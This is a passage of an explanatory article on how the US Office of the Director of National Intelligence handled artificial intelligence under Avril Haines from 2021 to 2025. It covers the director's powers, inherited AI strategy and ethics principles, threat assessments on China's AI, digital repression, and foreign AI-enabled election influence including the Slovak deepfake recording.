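# Artificial intelligence at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence under Avril Haines, 2021–2025

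## The director's powers and the AI policy Haines inherited

Avril Haines was the US Director of National Intelligence (DNI) from January 2021 to January 2025. The DNI leads and coordinates the country's intelligence agencies and advises the president on intelligence. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, came to wide public attention during her term, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The agencies told Congress about foreign governments' AI in yearly threat assessments, and officials warned that foreign governments were using AI to influence the 2024 election. In her last week, Haines's office issued a binding directive on the agencies' own use of AI. What these efforts could achieve depended on the powers of a rather unusual office and on AI policy that her predecessors had begun.

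### What the director can and cannot do

Congress created the post of director of national intelligence (DNI) in 2004, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the discovery that the FBI and the CIA had each held information that nobody put together. In December 2024, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines*, Haines still gave this as a main reason for having a DNI. The intelligence community has 18 agencies, officially called elements. One is the DNI's own staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Nine are in the Defense Department, the CIA is independent, and the rest belong to departments such as State, Energy, Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security. Haines worried that this structure makes it easy for each agency to serve its nearest client and lose sight of national priorities.

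The layout is also the main limit on the DNI. The director does not run the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery. Both sit under the secretary of defense. Department heads must consult the DNI before choosing who leads an intelligence element, and in many cases need the DNI's agreement, as a nominee explained in written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2026). A say in who gets the job is a good deal less than command over what that person then does. Senators know this. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for John L. Ratcliffe* (2020), they asked Haines's predecessor outright whether he took the post to be a director of intelligence or a coordinator of it. (He preferred "leader".)

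The DNI's powers cover priorities, money, joint analysis and written rules. The director sets collection and analysis priorities for all 18 elements of the intelligence community and puts together the National Intelligence Program, the budget they share. The defense secretary controls a separate budget for military intelligence. Haines told the Council on Foreign Relations that her office received well over a thousand requests a year from the White House and other policy offices, most of them for one coordinated answer from agencies that might disagree. The answer is supposed to show any disagreement. She also described a lighter method, appointing a small team to push everyone else. Her counternarcotics office, for example, had fewer than ten people.

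The written rules matter most for AI. Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs) are the DNI's principal means of giving the agencies policy and direction, according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. Separate directives cover setting priorities, the budget, how analysts must write and, since January 17, 2025, artificial intelligence. Agreeing on such rules takes time. At Haines's confirmation hearing, Senator Ron Wyden asked about agencies buying Americans' personal data from commercial brokers, and she undertook to try to publish a framework for it. She did publish one, but told the Council that it had taken more than two years. That is a useful guide to how long AI rules might take, and an AI model can go from new to obsolete in less time.

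### Haines before she took office

Haines studied physics at the University of Chicago and then law at Georgetown. She worked as a lawyer at the State Department and in the White House, and on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Under President Obama she became deputy director of the CIA and then principal deputy national security adviser, a job in which she used the intelligence that agencies like the CIA produce. The Senate confirmed her as DNI on January 20, 2021, by 84 votes to 10, according to Ballotpedia's *Avril Haines*.

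Her known work on AI before that date was narrow but relevant. Between October 2017 and July 2020 she consulted for WestExec Advisors, a strategy firm, averaging less than a day a month and earning $68,706. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Avril D. Haines* lists her clients there as JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Facebook and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Part of her advice was on how the Defense Department should test machine learning systems, software that learns its behavior from data. She wrote a report on that question with Michèle Flournoy and Gabrielle Chefitz of WestExec, sponsored by Open Philanthropy and published in October 2020.

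*Building Trust Through Testing*, as summarized by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that rigorous testing speeds up adoption, because commanders will not field a system they have no reason to trust. The obstacles it names include brittleness (a system performs well until conditions shift slightly), a shortage of suitable data, and the difficulty of fitting AI into larger systems. It calls for a coordinating body in the defense secretary's office and a testing framework scaled to risk. At the launch, which CSET reported in *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, Haines said the field would have to meet high standards, and asked whether the Pentagon could do that "in a way that actually promotes innovation as opposed to stifling it". So she arrived with a view about how governments should adopt AI,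 which concerned reliability and procurement and had little to do with what foreign governments might do with the technology.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2023), the printed transcript of Haines's public hearing on January 19, 2021, contains no exchange about AI. Haines came closest in her opening statement, when she spoke of turning "the ongoing technological revolution from a threat to an advantage" by integrating new technologies into intelligence work. Senator Mark Warner said he was particularly concerned about China's efforts to dominate new technologies, but he didn't name any of them.

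The senators spent much of the morning on China. Warner asked whether China under Communist Party rule was an adversary. Haines replied that it was adversarial on some issues and a partner on others, such as climate change, and that on espionage it was plainly an adversary. Senator Ben Sasse complained that the agencies had promised a shift toward Asia for years and had not hired or briefed accordingly, and she agreed to report back within six months. Her written answers are a little firmer. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021), Senator John Cornyn asked if China was the top national security threat, and she answered that it was the "top nation-state" threat, which leaves room for pandemics or terrorism. She wrote at some length about Chinese equipment in 5G phone networks. AI appears once in the 55 questions and answers, where Cornyn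 asked about her consulting clients.

At the January 2021 confirmation hearing, neither Haines nor the senators who would oversee her treated AI as a subject that needed its own question. This is limited evidence of their priorities, because the hearing took place two weeks after the attack on the Capitol and shortly after the discovery of SolarWinds, a major Russian hack of government networks, and those subjects crowded out many others.

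### The policy already in place

In January 2019, two years before Haines took office, then DNI Dan Coats and his deputy Susan Gordon released a strategy for "augmenting intelligence using machines", or AIM. ODNI's *The AIM Initiative* first argues that agencies were collecting data far faster than they could hire people to look at it. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had estimated that, at the accelerating pace of collection, his field would need more than eight million imagery analysts by 2037. Russia and China were investing in the same technology, and private companies were spending more on it than the whole US government.

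Coats and Gordon sorted the work by how soon it could produce results. The immediate tasks were to set up shared computing, make data usable, and gather intelligence on how adversaries used AI. In the short term, agencies should adopt the best commercial and open-source "narrow" AI, which is built for a single task. In the medium term, they should fund what the market would not supply, mainly AI that combines different types of intelligence and methods for making AI dependable. The longest-term work was basic research on what the strategy calls "sense-making", which aimed to give people and machines a common model of a situation so that each had grounds to trust the other.

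The document was more careful about AI's weaknesses than slogans such as Gordon's "If it is knowable, and it is important, then we know it" suggest. An image classifier trained on photographs taken from the ground may fail on pictures taken from above. Models become less accurate as the world changes from what was in their training data, and many produce results without showing how they were reached. The document gave a further weakness as the reason for keeping people involved: fooling an algorithm takes much less effort than building one, and tiny changes to an image can be enough. Almost four years before ChatGPT, it also noted that commercial AI could already produce cheap, high-quality forgeries of audio and video, and directed the agencies to develop ways to counter them.

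AIM also ran into the limits of the office's powers. It declared that machine learning models, and the labeled data behind them, belonged to the whole community and not to the agency that made them. But agencies were to share training data "to the maximum extent allowable", which left much to the discretion of whoever decided what was allowable. AIM seems to acknowledge the difficulty, since it says the result should be the community's plan and not ODNI's plan for the community, but the strategy had no means of its own to compel this.

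The other part of the inheritance was ethical guidance. In July 2020, under Ratcliffe, ODNI published six principles of AI ethics for the intelligence agencies. Officials using AI should:

- respect the law, including privacy and civil liberties, and act with integrity;
- be as open with the public as secrecy allows, and be able to say who is accountable for a system and its results;
- identify and reduce bias;
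- keep human judgment in the process, above all where an action could deprive people of freedoms;
- make systems secure and resilient against attack;
- draw on the wider scientific community.

A longer framework, released with the principles, turned them into questions for people who buy, build or use an AI system. The questions cover what the system is for, whether something less risky could do the job, who is accountable for it at each stage, whether it has been tested under the conditions it will face, and who will notice if its accuracy slips after an update. The framework also calls for staff to document a model's purpose, limits, data and versions, and to review it periodically. The questions on testing resemble those in Haines's own report, published three months later. ODNI described the framework as a living guide and explicitly not a checklist, so an official could skip a question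 without breaking a rule. In 2021 there were no binding requirements specific to AI that applied equally to all 18 elements of the intelligence community.

Haines set out her own direction in August 2023 in the National Intelligence Strategy, a plan that the DNI issues roughly every four years. The first of its six goals, on competition with rival powers, lists AI among the things the agencies should harness, along with open-source material, "big data" and advanced analytics. None of the goals is about AI itself. In 2024, Haines told the Council on Foreign Relations that five of the six were largely about management, and listed recruitment, systems that work together, and "bringing in technology in a way that makes sense". The strategy gives AI a much smaller place than Coats and Gordon had, which seems surprising nine months after ChatGPT's release. This may be because a plan for the whole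 enterprise will treat any technology as a means, or because ODNI had not yet worked out what generative AI changed, but the strategy doesn't show which.

### How to read what the office said

The public record on AI consists of three kinds of statement, which carry different weight. An assessment is the agencies' joint judgment. The best-known is the Annual Threat Assessment, the unclassified report that the DNI presents to Congress. In a speech, interview or answer to a senator, Haines may be giving that joint judgment or her own opinion. A directive is an order to the agencies that holds until a director changes it. For example, the Federation of American Scientists lists a directive on diversity that ODNI issued in October 2024 and withdrew in January 2025.

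The phrase "we assess" introduces an inference from evidence rather than an established fact. ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, assigns probability ranges to terms for likelihood. "Likely" or "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance, "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" means 95 to 99 percent. Confidence levels, which can be high, moderate or low, instead describe the quality of the sources and reasoning, so analysts can have high confidence that something is unlikely. Under ICD 203, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

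Haines was fairly careful about whose view she was giving. In a written answer about SolarWinds, she reported that the government's response group "assesses" that the hackers meant to gather intelligence. She then added that the Department of Homeland Security saw a grave risk, "and I agree", which made that judgment partly her own. Her spoken remarks are harder to attribute. She said that she took her talking points for briefings to allies before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine from the analysts and never cleared them with policy officials, so remarks in her voice could be the agencies' analysis almost word for word. When senators asked what the government should do, she tended to reply that the agencies supply the intelligence and policymakers choose the response, so her public remarks are a poor source for a program of AI regulation.

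Most of the intelligence behind the assessments is secret, so readers outside government can check the conclusions only against later events. Much about the agencies' own use of AI is also secret. The 2019 strategy mentions plans for a classified activity meant to secure an advantage "for years to come", but gives no details. Public examples tend to be general, such as the three that an intelligence officer gave to OODA Loop, a trade publication: the NSA processing human language, the NGA sorting imagery for people to review, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, finding useful material in large amounts of data. AI got little attention in the public part of Haines's confirmation hearing, but senators took her into a closed session about half an hour later, and their questions there are not public.

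## What Haines and the threat assessments said about China and AI

Haines and her analysts connected AI with China more often than with any other foreign government. The Annual Threat Assessments moved from a general concern about Chinese technology in 2021 to a list of particular AI uses in 2024. Haines explained China's motives in testimony to Congress, and in a 2023 speech she described how China and other governments use digital tools against their own people.

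### The assessments year by year

ODNI (2021), the first threat assessment of Haines's term, went to Congress in April of that year. Its chapter on China doesn't mention AI. Analysts called China the top threat to American technological competitiveness because it was pursuing commercial and military technology by every means from public investment to theft. They wrote that China led the world in using surveillance systems and censorship to suppress dissent, particularly among minorities such as the Uyghurs, and was using its pandemic aid to export surveillance tools. Some of those systems relied on AI, especially facial recognition, but the analysts described how police used them without discussing the underlying technology. They also judged that China could cause local, temporary disruption to US infrastructure by cyberattack.

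AI had a clearer place in ODNI's counterintelligence work. In October 2021 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the part of ODNI that coordinates defenses against foreign spying, began a campaign to warn companies and universities about foreign efforts to acquire technology in AI, quantum science, biotechnology, semiconductors and autonomous systems. Its warnings covered theft as well as lawful routes such as joint ventures and recruitment. The center could only advise and had no power to block an investment or tell a laboratory whom to hire.

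ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2022) was already out of date when it was released. Analysts had stopped taking in information in January, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and ten months before ChatGPT. The China chapter opens with Xi Jinping's aim of making China the preeminent power in East Asia, and with pressure on Taiwan. According to *Lessons from The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, the written report gave China the most prominence, but the public testimony was largely about Ukraine.

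ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) used information available as of January 18, 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its passage on Chinese technology repeats the "top threat" judgment and then turns mostly to supply chains and chips. China was building more chip factories than any other country, and analysts cited a forecast that its share of world capacity would rise from 11 percent in 2019 to 18 percent in 2025. But Western export controls were pushing it toward older, simpler chips. That matters for AI because training a large model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and simpler chips are a poor substitute even in large numbers.

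ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) devotes far more space to AI. Analysts listed it among five technologies that Beijing was prioritizing, along with advanced energy, biotechnology, quantum science and semiconductors. One state-owned enterprise had signaled that it would invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries, including AI. China had also announced a Global AI Governance Initiative to win support abroad for its approach to governing the technology. The analysts now saw progress on chips. They judged that Chinese firms could make advanced 7-nanometer chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining, but would struggle to produce cutting-edge chips in volume and at high quality without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

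The analysts were cautious about China's military use of AI. They described the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, as "researching" AI, rather than fielding it, for missile guidance, target detection and identification, and autonomous systems. They said the army was already deploying other new technology to process information at machine speed and giving commanders systems to help them make decisions. The analysts were much firmer about surveillance, judging that Chinese AI firms were already world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance. They also judged that China's intelligence services were rapidly improving their AI and data analysis and would try to use more of both against political targets abroad.

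Haines was talking about generative AI by April 2023. In the 2024 assessment, it comes up under influence operations by China and Russia, the design of new technologies, and transnational repression, which means pursuing critics who live abroad. ODNI thought governments were likely to exploit it for such repression over the next several years. The analysts also described its uses in drug discovery, where a model that predicts how a compound will behave can spare chemists much of the laboratory work on compounds that would fail.

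The most alarming sentence on AI in the series comes from the same assessment, which said that new models were moving AI into its "industrial age", with potentially huge economic effects and unintended consequences ranging from deepfakes to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. The analysts did not link the viruses or chemical weapons to any country or give a probability or date, so the sentence lists possible outcomes without predicting them. Their separate passage on biological weapons names bioinformatics, synthetic biology and gene editing as sources of new threats, but not AI.

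Senator Mike Rounds sought more detail at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on March 11, 2024. He cited these pages and said that China and Russia might use AI to develop biological weapons very quickly, a threat he considered as serious as any other the country faced. FBI Director Christopher Wray responded by talking about protecting American AI from theft. He said that China had a bigger hacking program than every other major nation combined and argued that stolen AI would make that program far more powerful. No other witness addressed Rounds's point about biological weapons in the open session. Publicly, the agencies raised the possibility of AI-designed weapons in one sentence and never explained it.

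### Why Xi Jinping wanted AI

The assessments list China's actions, and Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment*, gave the senators an argument about why China was taking them.

China's economy was weak, with youth unemployment around 14.9 percent, heavily indebted local governments, a shrinking property market and an aging population. Xi Jinping nevertheless would not stimulate consumption on any large scale. He was counting on investment in AI, high-performance computing, robotics and advanced manufacturing to raise productivity and bring growth later. That made him vulnerable to anyone who could cut off the technology, and he was increasingly worried that the United States would.

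Haines said China's leaders were responding by trying to develop more technology at home, expanding efforts to "acquire, steal, or compel the production of" intellectual property from other countries, and using coercion to gain control of critical global supply chains. Over the previous year, she said, they had also changed how they retaliated against the United States, imposing some real costs on US firms while holding back enough to avoid hurting China. She gave no examples, but two from 2023 fit. In May, China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and in August it began to require licenses for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chipmaking.

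The argument is plausible, and parts of it can be checked in this way, though the claim about Xi's state of mind can't be because the intelligence behind it is secret. Haines did not address the implication that, if fear of American interference drives China toward self-reliance and theft, export controls produce some of the behavior they are supposed to contain. The written assessment comes close to making this point in its foreword, which warns that adversaries often take US efforts at deterrence as proof that the United States means to contain them. Whether the controls were justified despite this effect was a policy question, and Haines left such questions to others.

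She gave nearly the same statement to the House the next day. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *2024 Annual Threat Assessment* (2024), the transcript of that hearing, shows the chairman, Mike Turner, listing AI among the fields in which China was advancing through investment, acquisition and theft. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat, was more relaxed. "If we continue to innovate the way we always have, we will win," he said. He thought that China could not compete with American entrepreneurial culture, and that the harder job was getting commercial innovation into the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon.

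Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked how the agencies were protecting chipmakers. General Timothy Haugh, director of the NSA, said he expected China to be relentless in stealing intellectual property, and described unclassified warnings that his agency issues with the FBI, companies and allied governments. Wray added that the FBI had counterintelligence task forces in all 56 field offices.

The other matter was TikTok, which Marco Rubio treated as a question about AI. The app's recommendation algorithm learns from what people watch, and it belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese company. Rubio argued that the algorithm cannot work unless its owner has access to the data, so it makes little difference where TikTok stores the data. He then asked Wray whether ByteDance would have to obey if the Communist Party ordered it to hand over the data, favor a candidate, or set Americans against one another. Wray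 said each time that it would, and added that such manipulation would be extraordinarily difficult to detect. The exchange was about what Chinese law allows, and neither man presented evidence that the party had given such an order.

### Three models of digital repression

Haines gave her fullest account of AI and authoritarian government on April 24, 2023, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Her subject was digital repression, a government's use of digital tools to censor, watch or intimidate people. That year's threat assessment was the first to have a whole section on digital authoritarianism, and she wanted more people outside government to work on it.

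In the ODNI transcript *Digital Authoritarianism* (2023), Haines said that the internet at first helped activists and a free press. Some governments were alarmed early, and after the Arab Spring uprisings many concluded that a connected public could bring them down. They tried to contain the technology, then learned to use it. She described three versions of the result.

China's repression is built on technology. China is better than Russia at censorship and surveillance, partly because it started earlier, and its "smart cities" use the same network of sensors for traffic management and political control. It openly presents this as a benefit of its system. Haines called China the world's leading perpetrator of repression across borders, and mentioned a US case from the week before against Chinese police officers for running thousands of fake accounts to harass dissidents.

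Russia relies on law and institutions. After invading Ukraine, it blocked more than 5,000 websites and threatened people with up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the war. It also fined Google, Meta and other foreign firms hundreds of millions of dollars for failing to remove banned content, and required large foreign firms to keep staff in the country, where the authorities could reach them. Russia puts more effort into disinformation than China does. Iran uses the crudest method, which is to shut off the internet. It did so 18 times in 2022, when protests followed the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody.

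Haines worried most about how easily other governments could copy these practices. China or Russia may deliberately export tools to keep a friendly leader in power or to reach their own exiles. But a leader can also buy cheap equipment, look at what Beijing or Moscow does and adapt their methods. Governments and others shut down the internet at least 187 times in 35 countries in 2022, a record. Journalists estimated the spyware business at $12 billion a year. Chinese companies often offered the lowest price to governments that had little ability to regulate or even run the systems, and Chinese law gave Beijing access to the companies' information.

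AI takes up a small part of the speech. Haines expected generative AI to make the tools of repression more sophisticated and harder to counter, and the only example she worked through was disinformation. She also expected governments to learn quickly how to use automated surveillance and "identity resolution", which means linking scattered records that belong to one person.

### The evidence on facial recognition exports

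Haines said in the speech that China has a comparative advantage in exporting facial recognition AI, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to get it from China than from elsewhere and more likely to do so during political unrest. She named no source, but her wording closely follows *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a working paper that the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman released in January 2023.

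The economists collected records of international deals in facial recognition and other advanced technologies, then compared the buyers' political systems and levels of unrest. They found that China's exports of facial recognition tilted toward autocracies and weak democracies. They did not find the same tilt in China's exports of other frontier technologies or in American exports of AI. Such governments therefore seem to be drawn to Chinese facial recognition in particular, not just to Chinese products in general.

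The paper is weaker on causes. A signed deal doesn't show how the police used the system, and records of deals will miss those that governments kept secret. The link with unrest is a correlation, so rulers may have bought the technology because they feared unrest, or an earlier crisis may have led to both the unrest and the purchase. The data also don't establish that the Chinese state directed the sales. Haines repeated the findings accurately, but in a speech about the spread of authoritarianism they could easily sound like proof of a Chinese plan. The evidence better supports her more careful point that leaders can buy these tools ready-made.

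### Her remedies, and an awkward messenger

Haines suggested directions for policy but gave few details. She wanted democracies to agree on norms first, because limits can't be enforced until they are set. She cited President Biden's then-recent order against government use of risky commercial spyware as a model for how one country can declare a practice unacceptable and invite others to join. Export controls could follow, and a license might require the buyer of a technology to report regularly on how it is used.

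She also wanted engineers to build in protection from the start, as they already try to do for cybersecurity. Technical standards could limit how systems store and combine personal data. She mentioned homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, as one way to keep separate records from becoming a tool of repression. She also stressed the importance of institutions, such as the privacy and civil liberties officers in US agencies. She said she had gone into law believing that it was the way to change society, and had come to think that culture and "soft law" matter as much. Asked how to keep the benefits of exported technology without the harms, she said the intelligence agencies were not responsible for solving that problem.

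Her host, Dan Baer, asked whether a US intelligence chief who warned the world about surveillance might be criticized because US agencies also spy. Haines said that the agencies of course spy, but that they do so within a robust legal framework, answer to overseers and should be as open as possible about their mistakes. She accepted the risk of embarrassment and saw it as a reason to speak, because she wanted to show how an intelligence service in a democracy differs from one that serves a ruler.

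The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, and the March 2024 hearing at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence tested it. Wray called the FBI's past failures to follow the rules on searching intercepted communications for Americans "wholly unacceptable", and reported that the surveillance court had since found 98 percent compliance. That is roughly the process Haines had described, including the failures. Purchased data are a harder case. Haines told the senators that information which seems harmless item by item can raise serious privacy problems once AI tools combine it, much as she had warned about foreign governments. Senator Wyden complained that there were virtually no rules on what agencies could buy. General Jeffrey Kruse of the Defense Intelligence Agency replied that his staff first remove data on US territory and citizens, but when Wyden asked which law or part of the Constitution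 limited such purchases, Kruse cited only internal guidelines and processes. Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, had overseers who could question these purchases in public, but they did not yet have a statute limiting them.

### AI and surprise

Baer also asked which risks of AI she had identified. Haines said she could not claim to understand all the implications of generative AI for her agencies, let alone the world, but she thought that it and other new technologies were "making it easier to be surprised by significant developments". Intelligence agencies exist largely to give warning, which they do by watching for signs that usually come before an event. A technology that changes quickly and comes mostly from private companies gives fewer familiar signs. She returned to the point in her 2024 testimony, listing new technology among the trends that made events harder to forecast.

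On January 20, 2025, the day Haines left office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering. It came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, in mathematics and coding, and anyone could download it. Less than a year earlier, the threat assessment had listed voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance as the fields in which Chinese AI firms led the world. Those technologies are sold mainly to police forces. The assessment did not mention Chinese language models as a strength or something to watch. Its judgment on chips held up better. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money had never been one.

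## Election warnings compared with what happened in 2024

Outsiders can check Haines's warnings about generative AI and elections more easily than her remarks on Chinese technology, because an election has a date and a result. Between April 2023 and May 2024, she said that AI would help more foreign governments and groups produce convincing propaganda for less money. Before the US election on November 5, 2024, ODNI published a series of updates on what the intelligence agencies were seeing. Russia, Iran and China all used AI in their influence operations, as she had said they would. But in the last two weeks of the campaign, the agencies publicly exposed several fake videos and did not describe any as AI-generated.

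### The warnings, April 2023 to May 2024

Haines's first public comment on AI and the 2024 election was fairly general. After her Carnegie speech in April 2023, Dan Baer asked whether the country was ready for AI-made disinformation. According to the ODNI transcript, she replied that foreign actors would be able to run more sophisticated campaigns and that her agencies were working to stay current so they could warn the public. She thought generative AI might also provide some tools for countering disinformation.

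Haines was more specific at the Senate's threat hearing in March 2024. She said that governments and other groups that wanted to spread propaganda abroad "no longer need to master a language" to write believable false content, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025). Foreign operators had often given themselves away with clumsy English, and fluent writers were hard to hire in large numbers. Language models remove much of that difficulty. More than 60 elections were due around the world that year.

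Senator Gillibrand then asked the witnesses whether they had seen adversaries who intended to use generative AI to deceive American voters. Wray wasn't sure he could say so. CIA Director William Burns said that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen had made AI videos to inspire lone attackers. Haines described a deepfake from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Zelensky rebutted it himself, with American help. The fake was unusually easy to rebut because he already had the world's attention. The agencies' public examples in March 2024 all came from abroad.

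Haines gave her fullest account of foreign threats to the election at a Senate hearing on May 15, 2024. *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* (Haines, 2024) described three trends. More foreign actors, including some that were not governments, wanted to influence elections. More commercial firms were selling influence services to governments, which made operations more skilled and their sponsors harder to identify. Generative AI and the analysis of very large data sets were adding to both problems.

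Haines argued that AI makes a reasonably sophisticated influence operation cheaper, so groups that could not previously afford one can enter, and those already active can produce more. They can also adapt a message to different languages and cultures, where they might once have translated a single text badly. She said AI also makes it harder to identify who is responsible. She did not explain why, but investigators often connect fake accounts by their repeated phrases and shared mistakes, and a model can vary the phrases and correct the mistakes.

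She judged the three main countries separately:

- Russia was the most active threat. It wanted to weaken trust in American institutions, widen social divisions and reduce Western support for Ukraine, and it had intelligence services, state media, proxies and online trolls to do this.
- China was growing more confident that it could influence elections but still feared exposure. Haines had no information suggesting that it would be more active in the presidential race than in 2020, when the agencies judged that it had not tried to change the result.
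- Iran was becoming more aggressive, using threats, disinformation and social media to stoke discord.

Of these three, she mentioned generative AI only in connection with China. But three weeks earlier, in CSIS's *Global Security Forum 2024* (2024), she had said that Russia was using generative AI to improve its messaging and that China was "not quite as sophisticated" in its use of such tools.

### Who would tell the public?

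Haines told the senators in May that the government had never been better prepared. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, an office within ODNI, coordinated the agencies' work on election threats. It also ran what she called a notification framework, meant to ensure that when the agencies collected intelligence about a foreign operation aimed at the election, the operation's target heard about it. Most notices were private, but officials could go public if exposure would make the operation less effective. The Cyber Post reported that the center's private warnings to campaigns, companies and other organizations had increased as the election approached.

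A separate group checked suspicious media by consulting outside experts and using Semantic Forensics, software from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The software looks for inconsistencies common in forged or AI-generated media, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. State and local officials could ask for the group's help through the FBI if the suspect item broke a law or had a foreign connection.

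The senators were less worried about detection than about how officials would respond. Marco Rubio imagined a convincing fake video, released within 72 hours of the vote, in which a candidate makes a racist remark. He asked who would tell the American people that it wasn't real. Haines answered "I could be the person", but said that state or local authorities might sometimes be a better choice (Klepper and Tucker, 2024, *Senators grill top U.S. intelligence officials*). Angus King, who had seen the notification framework, called it "a bureaucratic nightmare" (The Record, 2024, *Officials defend election security efforts*). He wanted decisions within 48 hours, because a warning in February would be no use for a November election. King was not reassured when Haines called the framework a "living thing".

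In 2020, former intelligence officials signed a letter suggesting that the story of Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. James Risch asked Haines who would have declared that letter false. She replied that it was not appropriate for her to decide what was true in such a case. King agreed that the government should not be the "truth police" (Nextgov, *Cyber, intel chiefs confident in election security but AI-manipulated content poses challenges*, 2024). He wanted ODNI to tell people when a claim came from a foreign operation and let them judge it themselves.

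That limit is sensible for an intelligence agency, but it leaves much of Rubio's question unanswered. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. An American political consultant had commissioned it, so there was no foreign operation for Haines to expose. The threshold for warning the public about foreign fakes was also uncertain. One official told reporters that a warning would depend on whether the campaign "could affect the election outcome", according to NBC News' *U.S. spy agencies are ready to warn voters about foreign election interference*. Nobody can establish that in 48 hours, and researchers often cannot even after several years.

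### The Slovak recording

Haines's main example in May came from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, someone released a fake recording in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be talking to a journalist, Monika Tódová, about rigging the vote. Haines said that people quickly showed it to be fake, but that Slovak law bars campaigning and media commentary for 48 hours before polls open, so news organizations and the government "struggled to expose the manipulation". She added that the victim lost "in a very close election". She did not say that the recording caused the defeat, though listeners would very likely draw that conclusion.

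Kőváry Sólymos (2023), the journalist who traced the recording in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, found a faster response than Haines described. The video file, a still picture with poor-quality audio and subtitles, was dated to the morning of September 28. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, shared it on Telegram at 12:05 p.m., and Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about three. The police issued a warning about an hour later. The news agency AFP published a fact-check shortly before ten that night, and Facebook labeled the video false the same day. Some platforms later removed it, but it stayed on Telegram.

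AFP's fact-checker counted more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 for one Instagram post. Harabin's Telegram post had about 13,000. The posts could be traced only as far as a private Telegram account. Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election on the same day, but Slovak officials could not prove a connection. Somebody used AI to disrupt the election, but no one has proven that a foreign government did it.

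Many journalists made stronger claims than Haines about the fake's effect. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said it had "swung" the vote. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper from early 2024, argues that the fake helped bring out disenchanted voters for the winner, Robert Fico, but describes its analysis as speculative because the data were limited.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, found it too simple to say that the recording caused Šimečka's defeat. Part of the evidence for that claim was that he seemed to lead in exit polls and then lost. They point out that Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and were less willing to talk to them. A more basic problem is that people answer exit polls after voting. Anyone the recording persuaded would already have voted accordingly, so a gap between the exit polls and the count can't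 measure its effect.

De Nadal and Jančárik also describe an electorate already receptive to Fico. Only 18 percent of Slovaks trusted their government, over half believed false stories about election manipulation, and pro-Russian websites had been active for more than a decade. They still take the recording seriously, because private messaging hides much of a fake's audience and politicians can spread a fake while claiming to believe it. They wrote a commentary and did not survey voters who had heard the recording, so their article weakens the case for a large effect but does not measure the actual effect.

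Fico's party won about 23 percent of the vote and Šimečka's about 18 percent, a gap of nearly 150,000 votes. The recording had roughly that many counted views, and most viewers will not have been Šimečka voters who then changed their minds. Uncounted emails and private messages leave some room for doubt, but the recording is very unlikely to have decided which party came first.

Haines herself had given a good reason for caution at CSIS, where she recalled that the United States had warned the world that Russia would invent a pretext for invading Ukraine. Europeans mostly believed the warning, but people in Africa and South America often did not, because many had already accepted Russia's claim that NATO was the aggressor. She said people are easier to convince of things that fit what they already think. If so, making propaganda cheaper and more fluent does not make it equally more persuasive.

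### What the agencies saw

ODNI's first briefings of July 2024 described AI as a "malign influence accelerant", according to The Washington Times (2024). Officials were then still watching for deepfakes of American politicians. ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024) supported another of Haines's trends, reporting that Moscow was using Russian influence-for-hire firms and that Chinese government bodies had worked with a technology company to produce content more efficiently and tailor it to local audiences.

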